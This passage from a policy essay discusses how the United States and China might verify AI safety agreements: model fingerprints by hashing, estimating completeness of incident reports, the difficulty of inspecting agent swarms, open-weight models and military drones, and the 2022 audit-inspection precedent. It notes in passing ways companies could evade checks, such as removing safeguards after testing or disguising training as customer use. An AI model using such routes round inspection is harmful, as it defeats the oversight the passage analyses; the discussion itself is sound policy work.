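Abiri points out that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and wants the two countries to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. To rely on each other's tests, the countries would need to know that the model a company released was the one it had tested. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, makes this fairly easy to check. Changing even one of the model's numbers changes the fingerprint, and an inspector can compare two fingerprints without learning anything else about the model.

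The fingerprint covers only the file, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and surrounding software, as OpenAI's later tests of the Hugging Face model showed. A company could pass a test with safeguards on and then remove them without changing the fingerprint. Inspectors would need to check the whole system, and check it again after release.

Neither government is likely to let the other test its best unreleased model. They could begin by separately testing the same open-weight model and comparing results, which would show whether each side's testers could find dangerous abilities. This would fit Kyle Chan of Brookings's suggestion that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

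Incident reports are easy to check for accuracy but hard to check for completeness. Suppose the United States reports 20 incidents to China in a year. Chinese companies independently discover ten, and five of these are among the 20. If the ten are a fair sample, the United States reported about half of all incidents, and the real total was about 40. But victims tend to notice the most disruptive incidents, which a government is also more likely to admit, so the United States probably reported less than half.

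### Why agents and open models are harder to check

A swarm needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run. If one chip can run ten agents at once, 10,000 agents need 1,000 chips, a hundredth of the number in the large data centre described above. The operator could spread those chips over dozens of ordinary sites in several countries, and satellite images would not reveal them. To find out what the agents were doing, an inspector would have to read their messages, which might contain customers' bank details and trade secrets.

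Inspectors looking for training also need to check running agents. Traditional training is fairly easy to recognise because thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks. But a model working through tasks in reinforcement learning looks much like one in ordinary use, so a laboratory could claim that its agents were serving customers when they were helping to train its next model.

Open-weight models are even harder to check. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Once people have downloaded it, nobody can count the copies, and users can remove its safeguards in private. The last good opportunity to check such a model is before its release, so an agreement on open models would have to concentrate on testing then, even though testers would have to guess how people might later modify the model.

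The military understanding that Bessent described may be the hardest to verify. The same drone can fly with or without an officer's approval, and its owner can switch between the two with a software update. Even an accurate log would not show whether the officer had thought about a decision or had approved 50 targets in a minute.

Inspectors can also learn more about what a country has built than about how it intends to use it, so inspections could only partly support the promise that Patell and Guest discuss in *Demonstrating Restraint*. An inspector could confirm that a data centre was running only permitted models, but a later government could expel the inspectors and use the same chips for something else. Verification would then give rivals some warning, but this would help only if they still had time to respond.

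China has accepted foreign inspectors when money was at stake. For years it refused to let American officials examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually force those companies off American exchanges if China kept refusing. The two countries reached an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining audit work they chose themselves. That December, the US audit regulator announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. Audit files are much less sensitive than frontier models, and only the Americans carried out inspections under this agreement. A similar arrangement for AI would require each country to offer the other something as valuable as access to American investors.
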